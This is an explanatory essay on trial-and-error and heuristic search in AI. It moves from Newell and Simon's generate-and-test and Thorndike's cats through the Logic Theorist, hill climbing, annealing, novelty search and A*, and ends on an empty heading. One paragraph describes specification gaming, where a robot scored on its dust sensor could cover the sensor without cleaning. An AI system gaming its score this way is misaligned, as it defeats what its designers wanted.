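# Trial and error as a search strategy in artificial intelligence

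## What is trial-and-error search?

Trial-and-error search is a way of solving problems by proposing answers and testing them until one passes or the searcher gives up. People use it to open locks and repair engines, and chemists have long used it to find drugs. The first artificial intelligence programs, in the 1950s, used it to prove theorems and choose moves in games.

Trial-and-error search generates possible solutions to a problem and tests them until one passes. For example, someone who has forgotten the combination to a bicycle lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, can try every combination in order from 0000 to 9999. Counting up generates the combinations, and pulling on the shackle tests them. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the text of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, defines a problem in terms of these two parts. To state a problem is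 to specify a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and to solve it is to generate something that passes the test. Researchers now often call the test a verifier. The set of all candidates is called the search space, which for the lock has 10,000 members.

Newell and Simon offered this definition as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something they do not know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Plato replied that people recollect what they knew in a previous life. The lock example suggests a simpler answer. The owner does not know the combination, but can search for it because they know that dialling it will open the lock.

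A problem solver may be able to test for an answer without being able to generate it directly. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but Newell and Simon pointed out that neither people nor machines had a generator of winning moves. Both generated moves and then had to judge how promising each one was, using approximate and often mistaken measures.

### How a search space grows

Many generators build a candidate in steps. The owner of the lock sets the first dial, which allows ten choices, then the second, which allows ten more for each of those, and so on. The choices form a tree. The number of next steps available at each point is the branching factor, B, and the number of steps from the start to a finished candidate is the depth, D. The tree has Bᴰ complete paths, which for the lock's four dials is 10⁴, or 10,000.

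At one combination a second, trying all 10,000 combinations of a four-dial lock takes less than three hours. A lock with ten dials has 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take about 317 years at the same speed. A machine could work a thousand times faster, but adding three more dials would cancel that gain. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dials. Because of this kind of growth, Newell and Simon warned against relying on fast computers to make up for a generator that does not distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

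A better generator can lower B. Newell and Simon's example is a simple equation, such as 7X + 4 = 3X + 20. A crude generator produces the whole numbers in order and substitutes each one. Zero gives 4 on the left and 20 on the right, one gives 11 and 23, and the two sides agree on the fifth attempt, at X = 4. If the answer were 4.5, this generator would run forever, because it never produces fractions. Somebody who knows algebra instead compares the equation with the form they want, "X = some number", and removes the differences. Subtracting 3X from both sides leaves 4X + 4 = 20, subtracting 4 leaves 4X = 16, and dividing by 4 gives X = 4.

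Each of those steps preserves the equation's solution, so part of the test is built into the generator. The branching factor is one. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, but not as trial and error, writing that "though there were a few trials, there was no error". I take trial and error to begin where the searcher's knowledge leaves more than one step open and some of the candidates will fail.

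### Exhaustive, selective and optimal search

Trial and error can be systematic, despite its reputation for being haphazard. The owner who works from 0000 to 9999 is using trial and error. This search is also exhaustive, meaning that it will try every candidate if necessary, so it cannot miss the combination.

Suppose the owner now remembers that the combination was probably somebody's birthday, written as day and month. There are only 366 such dates. Trying them first changes the order of the search, but the owner is still certain to open the lock as long as they go on to the other 9,634 combinations if the dates all fail. If the owner stops after the dates, the search is selective, meaning that it uses information about the problem to leave most of the candidates untried, and it is no longer guaranteed to open the lock.

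Selection of this kind works only if the search space has some pattern that the generator can detect and act on. If the owner had set the dials at random, no order of trying the settings would be better than any other. Newell and Simon made the general point that where solutions lie at random in the search space, one searcher can beat another only by luck.

An optimal search is guaranteed to return the best solution. For example, a driver might want the shortest route that leaves a depot, delivers to ten towns and returns. The towns can be visited in 3,628,800 orders. Measuring every route and keeping the shortest is both exhaustive and optimal. A driver who instead accepts the first route under 50 km would still go through the whole list if necessary, but might miss a shorter route, so this search is not optimal. A driver who always heads for the nearest remaining town constructs only one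 route, which may be a poor one.

The driver can also skip most of the routes and still be certain of finding the shortest. Say the best complete route so far is 40 km long, and the driver is considering routes that begin with three particular towns in a particular order. If that opening stretch alone is 43 km, every route that begins with it is too long, so the driver can discard all 5,040 orders of the other seven towns without measuring any. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound. How many routes it skips depends on the map and on how early the driver finds a good route, and on some maps it may skip few. When it skips many, the search is both selective and optimal, because the driver has proof that none of the skipped routes could be the shortest.

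### Two senses of "heuristic"

Some of the confusion here comes from the word "heuristic", which researchers use in two ways. In 1957, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw used it for a procedure that may solve a problem but is not guaranteed to. They were writing about the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in logic, and contrasted heuristics with algorithms, by which they meant procedures that do guarantee a solution.

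This sense is still current, but it has changed since 1957, when the phrase "heuristic algorithm" would have been close to a contradiction. *Heuristic algorithms*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes procedures that use guided search to find good solutions in a practical time, without proof that the solutions are the best. The worry in 1957 was that a procedure might find no solution at all, whereas the procedures IEEE describes may miss the best one.

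In its other sense, a heuristic is a rule or an estimate used within a search to guide it. For example, suppose the delivery driver has a partial route of 37 km, still under the record of 40 km, and its latest town lies 6 km from the depot in a straight line. The driver must eventually return to the depot, and no road is shorter than the straight line, so the finished route must be at least 43 km long and the driver can drop it. The straight-line distance is often a poor estimate of the remaining distance because it ignores the towns still to visit. But it never leads the driver to discard the shortest route, as an estimate that was sometimes too high could, because it is never more than the actual remaining distance.

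So a procedure can use a heuristic and still guarantee the best answer. Whether a particular heuristic search method guarantees the best answer depends on its estimate and how it uses that estimate.

### From animals to programs

Psychologists studied trial and error long before there were computers. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894, revised 1903), Morgan described how his fox terrier, Tony, learned by trial and error to let himself out into the road. The dog would put his head under the latch of the garden gate, lift it, and wait for the gate to swing open. Someone who saw only this finished behavior might think that Tony understood how the latch worked.

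Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, watched the dog Tony learn to open the gate. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall beside it, putting his head out between the railings in different places for three or four minutes. He happened to put his head under the latch, but had already begun looking out elsewhere when he noticed the gate opening. It took about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right spot. Morgan concluded that the dog never had any notion of how or why the trick worked. He used the words "trial and error" to describe how Tony learned to carry a stick with a heavy knob. Tony first seized the stick by the middle, but after an hour or two he had settled on a place near the knob, finding the centre of gravity without needing the concept.

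The American psychologist Edward Thorndike began the experimental study of trial and error in *Animal Intelligence* (1898). He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside and timed how long they took to escape by pulling a loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. A cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything until it happened to make the right movement. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, 30 on its second and 90 on its third. In the last few of its 24 trials, it took six or seven seconds.

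Two of Thorndike's other results illustrate the roles of the generator and the test. In one box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned to do this even though licking has no sensible connection with doors, which suggests that success alone was enough to select the act. The box with a thumb latch was much harder, and five of the eight cats he tried in it failed. Thorndike observed that an animal can learn an act only if its natural or previously learned activity produces it. Similarly, a test is no help if the generator never produces the solution, as in the earlier example where the generator tried only whole numbers and the answer was 4.5.

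Not everyone accepted that animals solve problems this way. *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), by the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, reported that chimpanzees who could not reach some hanging bananas did nothing for a while and then suddenly stacked boxes to climb on. According to *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024), Köhler introduced "insight" as a technical term for this sort of intelligent reasoning, which he thought went beyond trial-and-error learning. But the chimpanzees could have been considering and rejecting possibilities in their heads while they sat still. Chess programs search in much this way, trying moves on an internal board before making one on the real board.

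Engineers soon built trial and error into machines. In 1952 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, demonstrated a mechanical mouse that tried different directions through a maze while relays under the floor stored the ones that worked. The Logic Theorist followed a few years later, and by 1976 Newell and Simon could describe generate-and-test as the basic cycle of many AI programs. They also proposed that problem solving in general works by heuristic search.

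Unlike many of these programs, Thorndike's cats retained something from earlier trials, so they escaped faster on later ones. A program can find a proof and begin the next problem no better prepared. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve their behaviour through rewards, is closer to what the cats did. Richard Sutton, one of its pioneers, described it to Communications of the ACM as learning from experience, in which the learner has to discover what to do because nobody supplies the correct action.

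### What belongs to the definition

Descriptions of trial and error usually list four features: it is used to find a solution rather than an explanation, it is specific to one problem, it does not find the best solution, and it needs little knowledge. Not all of these follow from the definition of trial and error, though they reasonably describe a person fiddling with a lock.

Trial and error does not have to explain why a solution works, because the search can end once a test establishes that a candidate does. A chemist who finds an effective drug by trying compounds may go on to discover why it works, but that is a separate inquiry with its own test. This holds even when the candidates are themselves explanations, such as scientific hypotheses, because passing the test does not explain why that hypothesis passed.

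The results of trial and error are often specific to one problem, but they don't have to be. A lock's combination is useless on other locks, but Thorndike's cats used some of what they learned in one box when they were put in another. A cat that had clawed its way out of one box was more inclined to claw in the next and less inclined to squeeze through holes, and cats with experience of six or eight boxes learned similar escapes more quickly.

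Trial and error can also find the best solution. If the search space is finite and small enough to search completely, keeping the best candidate so far guarantees finding the best overall. When only one solution exists, as with the lock, it is automatically the best. Trial and error usually misses the best solution when the space is too large to search completely and there is no way to rule out candidates without risking the loss of the best one.

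By definition, trial-and-error search needs only a way to generate candidates and a way to test them. It can work with very little other knowledge, which is why people fall back on it when they have no better idea. But it can also use a great deal of knowledge, as a chess program does when it judges positions. Even the two basic requirements may be hard to meet. A padlock's owner can reliably test a combination with one tug on the shackle, while a chemist may need years of clinical trials to find out whether a promising compound works.

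## How does feedback shorten a search, and when does it mislead?

A four-digit bicycle lock stays shut whether three digits are right or none are, so a failed attempt rules out one combination and gives no clue to the rest. An archer learns more from a miss, because the arrow's position shows how far off the shot was, and on which side, so the next one can be corrected. Feedback of this kind can cut a search from trillions of years to a few minutes, but it can also lead the searcher away from the solution.

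### The clicking safe

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calculated how much a little feedback can shorten a search. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. Someone searching blindly would have to try about half of them on average, or 5 × 10¹⁹. At one a second, that would take about 1.6 trillion years.

Now suppose the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. A burglar can turn the first dial until it clicks, which takes about 50 settings on average, then go on to the next. The ten dials take about 500 settings altogether, or a little over eight minutes.

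This saving depends on being able to test the parts separately. Each dial clicks when it is right, and it stays right whatever the burglar does to the others. Suppose instead that the dials worked in five pairs, and a pair clicked only when both of its dials were right. Each pair has 10,000 settings, so the burglar would need about 5,000 attempts per pair, or 25,000 for all five, which would take about seven hours. With two groups of five dials, the search would take about 10¹⁰ attempts and more than 300 years. The number of attempts rises exponentially with the number of dials in each group, but only in proportion to the number of groups.

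*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) had already made the same point with a larger system. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, imagined 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second, like switches that flip at random. If all 1,000 switches must be right in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If each switch flips until it is right and then stops before the next one starts, the average wait is about 33 minutes. If they all start together and each stops once it is right, the average wait is about 11 seconds. Ashby gave eight minutes and half a second for the two faster cases because he multiplied by the probability where his formulas divide by it, but this error does not affect his conclusion.

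The switches have to stay set, or the early successes would be lost while the searcher worked on the rest. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep telephoning. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he takes a call. Assuming a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000. In problem solving, a partial result that is recognisably nearer the goal plays the same role as one of Hora's stable units.

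Few real problems divide into separate parts as neatly as the safe. In Ashby's example of chewing, a movement of the tongue may be wrong when the teeth are closing and right when they are opening, so it cannot be judged without knowing what the jaw is doing. Similarly, a learner driver who can only just steer may find that changing gear sends the car towards the pavement. Ashby concluded that a system whose parts all affect one another would take almost unlimited time to adapt by chance, while one whose parts are fully separate would adapt quickly but be too simple to represent an animal. He spent much of the rest of the book on systems in between, whose parts are independent some of the time.

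Simon thought that all human problem solving mixed trial and error with selectivity. He traced the selectivity to feedback from the current search, such as clicks from a safe's dial, and to previous experience. Someone who has solved a similar problem can begin with whatever worked then, and may need little or no further search. A burglar who knows that safe owners often leave the factory combination unchanged would try it first.

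### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1956, drew on both sources. In *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon described how it performed on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive theorems of elementary logic from five axioms.

In these theorems, letters such as p and q stand for any statement, and "p implies q" is by definition another way of writing "not-p or q". Three rules produce new theorems from old ones:

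- Substitution puts any expression in place of a letter, as long as it does so everywhere the letter appears.
- Replacement exchanges "implies" and "or" using the definition above.
- Detachment takes two theorems, "A" and "A implies B", and concludes B.

Checking a proof is easy, because each step either follows the rules of inference or does not. Finding one is much harder. "Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine" illustrates this with an exhaustive method called the British Museum algorithm, named after the old joke that monkeys typing at random would eventually reproduce every book in the British Museum. The algorithm applies the rules to the axioms in every permitted way, then to the results, and continues until the target theorem appears. It would eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, but it generates the same list of theorems whatever the target. The paper estimates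 that proving the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica* this way would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove. An enormous number of theorems follow from the axioms, and almost all are irrelevant to any particular proof. By working backward, the program considered only steps that would lead to the target, and it could stop as soon as it reached an axiom or a theorem it already had.

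The program had four methods. The simplest was substitution, which looked for a known theorem that could be turned into the target by substitutions and replacements. If that failed, the program looked for easier problems whose solution would complete the proof. To prove B by detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. The other two methods, forward and backward chaining, applied to targets of the form "A implies C". In forward chaining, the program looked for a known theorem "A implies B", which left "B implies C" to prove. In backward chaining, it looked for "B implies C", which left "A implies B". It tried substitution on each subproblem, and if that didn't produce a proof, it applied the other methods to the subproblems in turn.

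A procedure called matching let the program work out what to substitute instead of guessing. For example, to prove Theorem 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", the program compared it piece by piece with one of the axioms, "(A or A) implies A". On the right, the axiom has A where the theorem has not-p, so A must become not-p. This turns the axiom into "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". By the definition of "implies", "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. Infinitely many expressions could replace A, and matching found the right one without trying any others. This resembles solving 7X + 4 = 3X + 20 by removing differences, since in both cases the generator uses part of the test.

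The program still chose which theorem to match by trial and error, going through its list of axioms and earlier theorems, most of which did not fit. It also drew on previous experience through this list, because each theorem added gave later proofs another place to stop.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose steeply with proof length, so selection had slowed the exponential growth of the search but not eliminated it.

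It had also removed the program's guarantee of finding a proof. The British Museum algorithm would eventually prove any provable theorem, but the Logic Theorist could not prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p". Whitehead and Russell prove it in a few lines. They already have "p or not-p", so they derive "(p or not-p) implies (p or not-not-not-p)" and get the theorem by detachment. The program's detachment method searched for such an implication only among the theorems it already had. This one was not among them, and the method could not set out to derive it.

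The authors found a smaller version of the same trade-off in a filter they called the similarity test. Matching two expressions took a lot of computation, so the program first compared some of their simple features, such as how many different letters appeared on each side, and skipped the match if the features differed. In the substitution method, this cut the number of attempted matches about tenfold.

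But the filter sometimes removed the right candidate. Theorem 2.07, "p implies (p or p)", follows immediately from the axiom "q implies (p or q)" if both letters become p. But the right side of the axiom has two different letters and the right side of the theorem has only one, so the program skipped the match and had to find a longer proof. Proving 2.07 took about five times as much work as it did without the filter. The filter was still useful overall because it saved work on most theorems.

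### Hill climbing

A test that scores each candidate, instead of just passing or failing it, allows a simpler kind of selective search. Hill climbing starts with any candidate, scores its near variants, moves to the best one if it is better than the current candidate, and repeats. It stops when no variant is better.

Suppose that an old radio has a tuning knob with ten positions, which give these signal strengths:

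| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A listener who starts at position 0 has a signal of 2. Position 1 gives 4, so the listener moves there, and then to position 2, which gives 7. The positions on either side give 4 and 5, so the listener stops and never reaches the strongest signal, which is 9 at position 7. Position 2 is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than all its near variants but not the best overall. Anyone who starts at positions 0 to 4 will stop at position 2, while anyone who starts at positions 5 to 9 will reach position 7.

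With ten positions, the listener might as well try them all. Hill climbing is more useful when there are many things to adjust. A radio with ten knobs, each behaving like the one in the table, whose signals add up, has 10¹⁰ settings. Each setting has at most 20 near variants, made by turning one knob one place. No knob is more than two places from the top of its nearest hill, so a climb takes at most 20 moves and scores little more than 400 settings. But each knob has only an even chance of starting on the side that leads to its best position, so on average only one climb in 1,024 reaches the best setting for all ten.

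Hill climbing also needs nearby variants to differ in score. On a plateau, where they all score the same, the searcher has no reason to prefer one direction to another. The bicycle lock is an extreme case because the combination that opens it scores 1 and the other 9,999 all score 0.

### Restarts and simulated annealing

The easiest remedy for local optima is to restart the search from other positions and keep the best result. In the radio example with one knob, half of the starting positions lead to the best signal, so the chance that five random starts all fail is 1 in 32. With ten knobs, finding the best setting would take 1,024 climbs on average, or at most about 430,000 tests, which is still far fewer than the 10¹⁰ possible settings. But each added knob doubles the average number of climbs. A listener who realised that the knobs' signals add up could tune each knob separately, trying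 all ten of its positions, and be certain of the best setting after 100 tests.

Random restarts discard the previous climb's progress. Simulated annealing lets the search go downhill sometimes, so that it can cross a valley to a higher peak. At each step the program picks a near variant at random. If the variant is at least as good as the current candidate, the program moves to it. If it is worse by an amount d, the program moves to it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is called the temperature. The program starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

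On the radio, moving from position 2 to position 3 reduces the signal from 7 to 5, so d is 2. At a temperature of 10, the program accepts this move 82% of the time, so the search moves almost freely. It accepts the move 37% of the time at a temperature of 2, and less than 2% of the time at 0.5. At every temperature, the program is less likely to accept a larger loss. For example, it accepts a drop of 4 only 14% of the time at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program rejects nearly every loss and the method becomes a form of hill climbing.

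The rule favours high peaks because they are harder to leave. To escape from position 2, the search has to go down from 7 to 3, a loss of 4. To escape from position 7 in the other direction, it has to go down from 9 to 3, a loss of 6. At a temperature of 1, the chance of accepting every downward step is 1.8% for the lower peak and 0.25% for the higher one. A search that crosses the valley several times while it cools is therefore more likely to end up on the higher peak. If it cools too quickly, it may never leave the peak it reached first.

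Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, took the rule from the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists use to simulate large numbers of interacting particles at a given temperature. Annealing means heating a metal and then cooling it slowly. The heat lets atoms move out of poor arrangements, and the slow cooling gives them time to settle into a good one. In the delivery driver's problem, known in mathematics as the travelling salesman problem, the order of towns corresponds to the arrangement of atoms, and the length of the route to its energy. Early in the search, the driver might swap two towns, find that the route is 2 km longer, and keep the change anyway.

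### When the score points the wrong way

Restarts and annealing help when the score is a reasonable but flawed guide. In some problems, the score points away from the solution for most of the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and give the example of a woven finger trap. A person with a finger stuck in each end naturally pulls the fingers apart, which tightens the weave. To escape, the person must first push them together, which seems to make matters worse. Lehman and Stanley argue that annealing, too, can fail where local optima are everywhere.

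A badly chosen score causes a different problem, because a search can achieve a high score without producing what the researchers wanted. Lehman et al., in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that this happens often in simulated evolution, and compare it to a genie who grants a wish to the letter. For example, if designers scored a cleaning robot on how little dust its sensor detected, a robot could score very well by covering the sensor, without cleaning anything. In a deceptive problem, by contrast, the solution does have the highest score, but the search has trouble reaching it.

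To test how much deceptive feedback can harm a search, Lehman and Stanley put simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that detected the direction of the goal. Each candidate in the search was a small neural network that turned these signals into steering and movement. The search was for one that could drive the robot to the goal within a fixed time.

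An evolutionary algorithm produced the networks. Such algorithms keep a population of candidates, make altered copies of the higher-scoring ones, and repeat the process. Recent systems combine them with language models to search for computer programs. Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. They ran it with three different ways of scoring the networks and kept its other settings the same.

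One score measured the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when its time ran out. Another measured novelty, calculated as the average distance from the robot's finishing point to the nearest finishing points in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual at the time. A robot stuck in the same corner as many others scored badly, and one that reached an empty part of the maze scored well. The goal played no part in the novelty score, and the program checked for it only to know when to stop. The third score was a random number, used as a control.

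There were two mazes, both with dead ends that led close to the goal. In the harder one, a robot had to go through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. Each version ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
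| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, closeness to the goal was useful feedback. It led to a solution in every run, whereas random scores did so in only about half. However, it needed about 56,000 robots on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than random scores. The robots it favoured collected in dead ends near the goal, while the route to the solution began with robots to which it gave low scores. Novelty search needed about 35,000 robots on average in the runs that succeeded.

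Straight-line distance was arguably a poor choice of score. Someone with a map could have scored each robot by the remaining distance along the corridors, and the dead ends would then have scored badly. The experiment does not show that aiming at a goal is a mistake in general, and the hard maze was designed to be deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* argues that a better score requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance, which is easy with a map but may be impossible for an ambitious goal that nobody has reached before. The paper also reports that novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked further than those evolved to walk far. A robot rewarded for distance may get better at falling forwards, which does not help it learn to walk.

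*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* goes further, claiming that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its score. The two mazes fit this pattern, but two cases are too few to establish it. A large search space does not by itself make a score misleading, since the clicking safe has a vast number of combinations and perfectly reliable feedback.

### How far novelty can go

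Novelty search still relies on assumptions about the problem, because someone has to decide which differences between candidates count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which is closely related to the task of reaching a particular place. Measuring novelty by how often the robots turned left would probably have been much less useful.

They tested how much this choice matters. When they divided the hard maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, novelty search still solved it, though it took about three times as long. It did much worse when they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite corners can be equally far from the goal, so if one was familiar, the other no longer counted as new, even if it was in a part of the maze that led to the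 solution. The grid was crude, but it still distinguished between robots that finished far apart.

Novelty search can work even when there are so many ways to behave differently that an exhaustive search would get lost. In one experiment, researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour. Two robots that finished in the same spot now counted as different if they had taken different paths. This vastly increased the number of possible behaviours, yet novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. The researchers suggest that this was because NEAT starts with simple networks. Elaborate, aimless paths generally need complicated networks, so the search would find simpler and more regular behaviour first.

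Removing two of the outer walls hurt novelty search far more. The robots could leave the maze and move over unlimited empty ground, and only 5 of 100 runs solved it. In the closed maze, the robots soon ran out of new places that were easy to reach, so they had to get better at steering around walls to finish somewhere new. Once the two walls were gone, a robot could always do so by heading off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze.

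Rewarding closeness to the goal did not help. It succeeded in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different from 5. The researchers could have restored a boundary by discarding every robot that left the maze. That would have been safe because they knew the solution lay inside. On an unsolved problem, a boundary drawn in the wrong place would exclude the answer, just as the Logic Theorist's similarity test excluded the short proof of 2.07.

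## What does a guarantee of the best answer cost?

A delivery driver can skip most routes and still be sure of finding the shortest by dropping every route that is certain to be longer than the best one so far. But the driver has to check every route that might be shorter, including many that turn out not to be. The guarantee requires this extra checking, which often takes far more work than finding the shortest route.

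### A*, step by step

The standard way to find the cheapest path with the help of an estimate is an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave the example of finding the shortest road between two cities. A* gives each place on the map a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to that place, and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance. The program keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored, and repeats three steps:

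1. Take the place with the lowest f from the list.
2. If it is the goal, stop and return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, expand it, which means finding every place one step further on and adding each to the list with its own f. If this gives a cheaper path to a place reached earlier, keep the cheaper path.

Suppose two routes lead from S to G. The road from S to A costs 1 and the road from A to G costs 5, so the route through A costs 6. The road from S to B costs 3 and the road from B to G costs 1, so the route through B costs 4. The estimate h is 1 at A and B, and 0 at G.

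| Place expanded | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 1 = 2; B: 3 + 1 = 4 |
| A | B: 3 + 1 = 4; G through A: 6 + 0 = 6 |
| B | G through B: 4 + 0 = 4 |

G now has the lowest score, so the program stops and returns the route through B, which has a cost of 4. It had already found a complete route when it expanded A, but it kept searching because B had a lower score than G, which meant there might be a lower-cost route through B.

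The answer is guaranteed to be the best because h is admissible, meaning that it is never higher than the true remaining cost. Suppose the program is about to accept the route that costs 6 when a route that costs 4 exists. It cannot have followed the cheaper route to its end, so some place on that route is still on the list, with the cheapest path to it already found. The g of that place is the true cost of the first part of the route, and its h is at most the true cost of the rest, so its f is at most 4. The program takes the lowest score first, so it would take that place before accepting a goal with a score of 6. The same argument works for any costs.

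An estimate that is too high can break the guarantee. If h at B were 4, when the true remaining cost is 1, B would score 7. The program would then accept the route through A, at a cost of 6, without expanding B.

In the original example, the program had to expand A to guarantee the best route, even though that route does not pass through A. The estimate at A was 1, so the program could not rule out a road from A to G with a cost of 1, which would have made a route of 2. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that, in general, any search that uses the same information and guarantees the best path must expand every place whose f is below the cost of that path. Apart from ties, A* expands no others. Their proof assumes that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than the cost of a step.

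The program expands fewer nodes when its estimate is more accurate. If h at A were 5, its true value, A would have a score of 6, and the program would expand only S and B.

### Paying less for a weaker guarantee

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael pointed out that someone who does not need the best path can use an estimate that is sometimes too high. For a city 3 km east and 4 km north, the straight-line distance is 5 km. Adding the two figures gives 7 km, which is easier to calculate and often closer to the distance by road. A search that uses the sum will usually find the best route and often expand fewer places, but it may return a worse one. The route can be arbitrarily worse if nothing limits how far an estimate can exceed the true distance.

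Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, sets a limit by controlling how far the estimate can be too high. It multiplies an admissible estimate by a weight w of at least 1:

f = g + w × h

With a weight of 4, A in the example scores 1 + 4 = 5 and B scores 3 + 4 = 7. The program expands A and reaches G at a cost of 6. Because 6 is lower than B's score, the program stops and returns the route through A, having expanded only S and A. The larger weight favours places that seem close to the goal, even where the estimate is badly wrong, as it is at A. Any weight below 3 would still have led to the best route.

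The returned route costs at most w times as much as the best route. As before, some place on the best route is on the list when the program stops. Its score is g + w × h, which is at most w × (g + h), and g + h is at most the cost of the best route. The program accepts the goal only if nothing on the list has a lower score, so the cost of the returned route is within the limit. Here the limit is 4 × 4 = 16, and the actual cost was 6.

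The program can often calculate a tighter limit once it has finished. In the example, the only place left on the list is B, where the unweighted g + h is 4. Any better route would have to go through B, so its total would be at least 4, and the answer is at most 1.5 times the best. _Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality_ (2019) develops a limit of this general kind. It describes a widespread belief that w greatly overstates the actual loss, but notes that published data are scarce.

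According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), a weighted search can often come close to the best solution in a small fraction of the time needed to find it. Many applications can tolerate a slightly longer route, and *UPath* (2026), a paper on finding paths across grid maps, notes that weighted A* is widely used where speed matters more than finding the best route.

*Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (Shperberg, Morad and colleagues, 2025) divides a search into two tasks. One is to find better solutions, which lowers the cost of the best solution so far. The other is to raise the lower bound, a cost that no solution can beat. An optimal search can stop only when these two costs are equal. The tasks often conflict, because the places most likely to lead quickly to a solution are not usually the ones that need ruling out. A higher weight lets the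 search stop while the best solution's cost is still above the lower bound.

### When the estimate is nearly perfect

A better estimate reduces the search needed to guarantee the best answer, but even an almost perfect one often does not make it negligible, as Helmert and Röger (2008) showed in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*. They studied planning problems, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They assumed an estimate that was always too low by the same small number of steps, which is far better than most real estimates.

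In one of their problems, called Gripper, a robot with two arms has to carry balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 actions and is easy to work out. The robot picks up two balls, carries them across, puts them down and goes back for more. But if the estimate is always one step too low, A* must expand 5,046,269 situations, about half of the 10,092,544 possible, before it can return such a plan. If the estimate is three steps too low, A* must expand all but 34 of them, so the estimate saves almost no work.

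The robot can carry the balls in any order, so there are an enormous number of 47-action plans, and together they pass through half of all the situations. When the estimate is one step too low, each of these situations has a score of 46 and so might belong to a 46-action plan. No such plan exists, but A* has to check every one of these situations to rule it out.

This result is consistent with an earlier theorem of Pohl's, which assumed that there was a single goal and that only one path led to each situation. Under those assumptions, he proved in 1977 that if the error is constant, the work A* does grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. Gripper breaks the second assumption, because the robot can reach the same situation by moving the same balls in many different orders. Helmert and Röger point out that all the common planning benchmarks break it too.

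They proved similar results for families of lift and block-stacking problems. For example, A* must expand at least 103 million situations to move the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom when its estimate is one step too low. They also measured how the number of expanded situations grew on problems from past planning competitions, because the proofs concerned worst cases. The growth was clearly exponential for Gripper and the lift problems, but the evidence was less conclusive for the block and delivery problems.

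Gripper is only hard for a program that treats every ball as different. The balls are interchangeable, as are the robot's arms, so a program only needs to track where the robot is and how many balls are in each place. With 16 balls, this leaves 96 situations instead of 10 million. Helmert and Röger concluded that, beyond a certain point, researchers would gain more from detecting symmetries like this than from refining the estimate.

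### Separate contests for finding and proving

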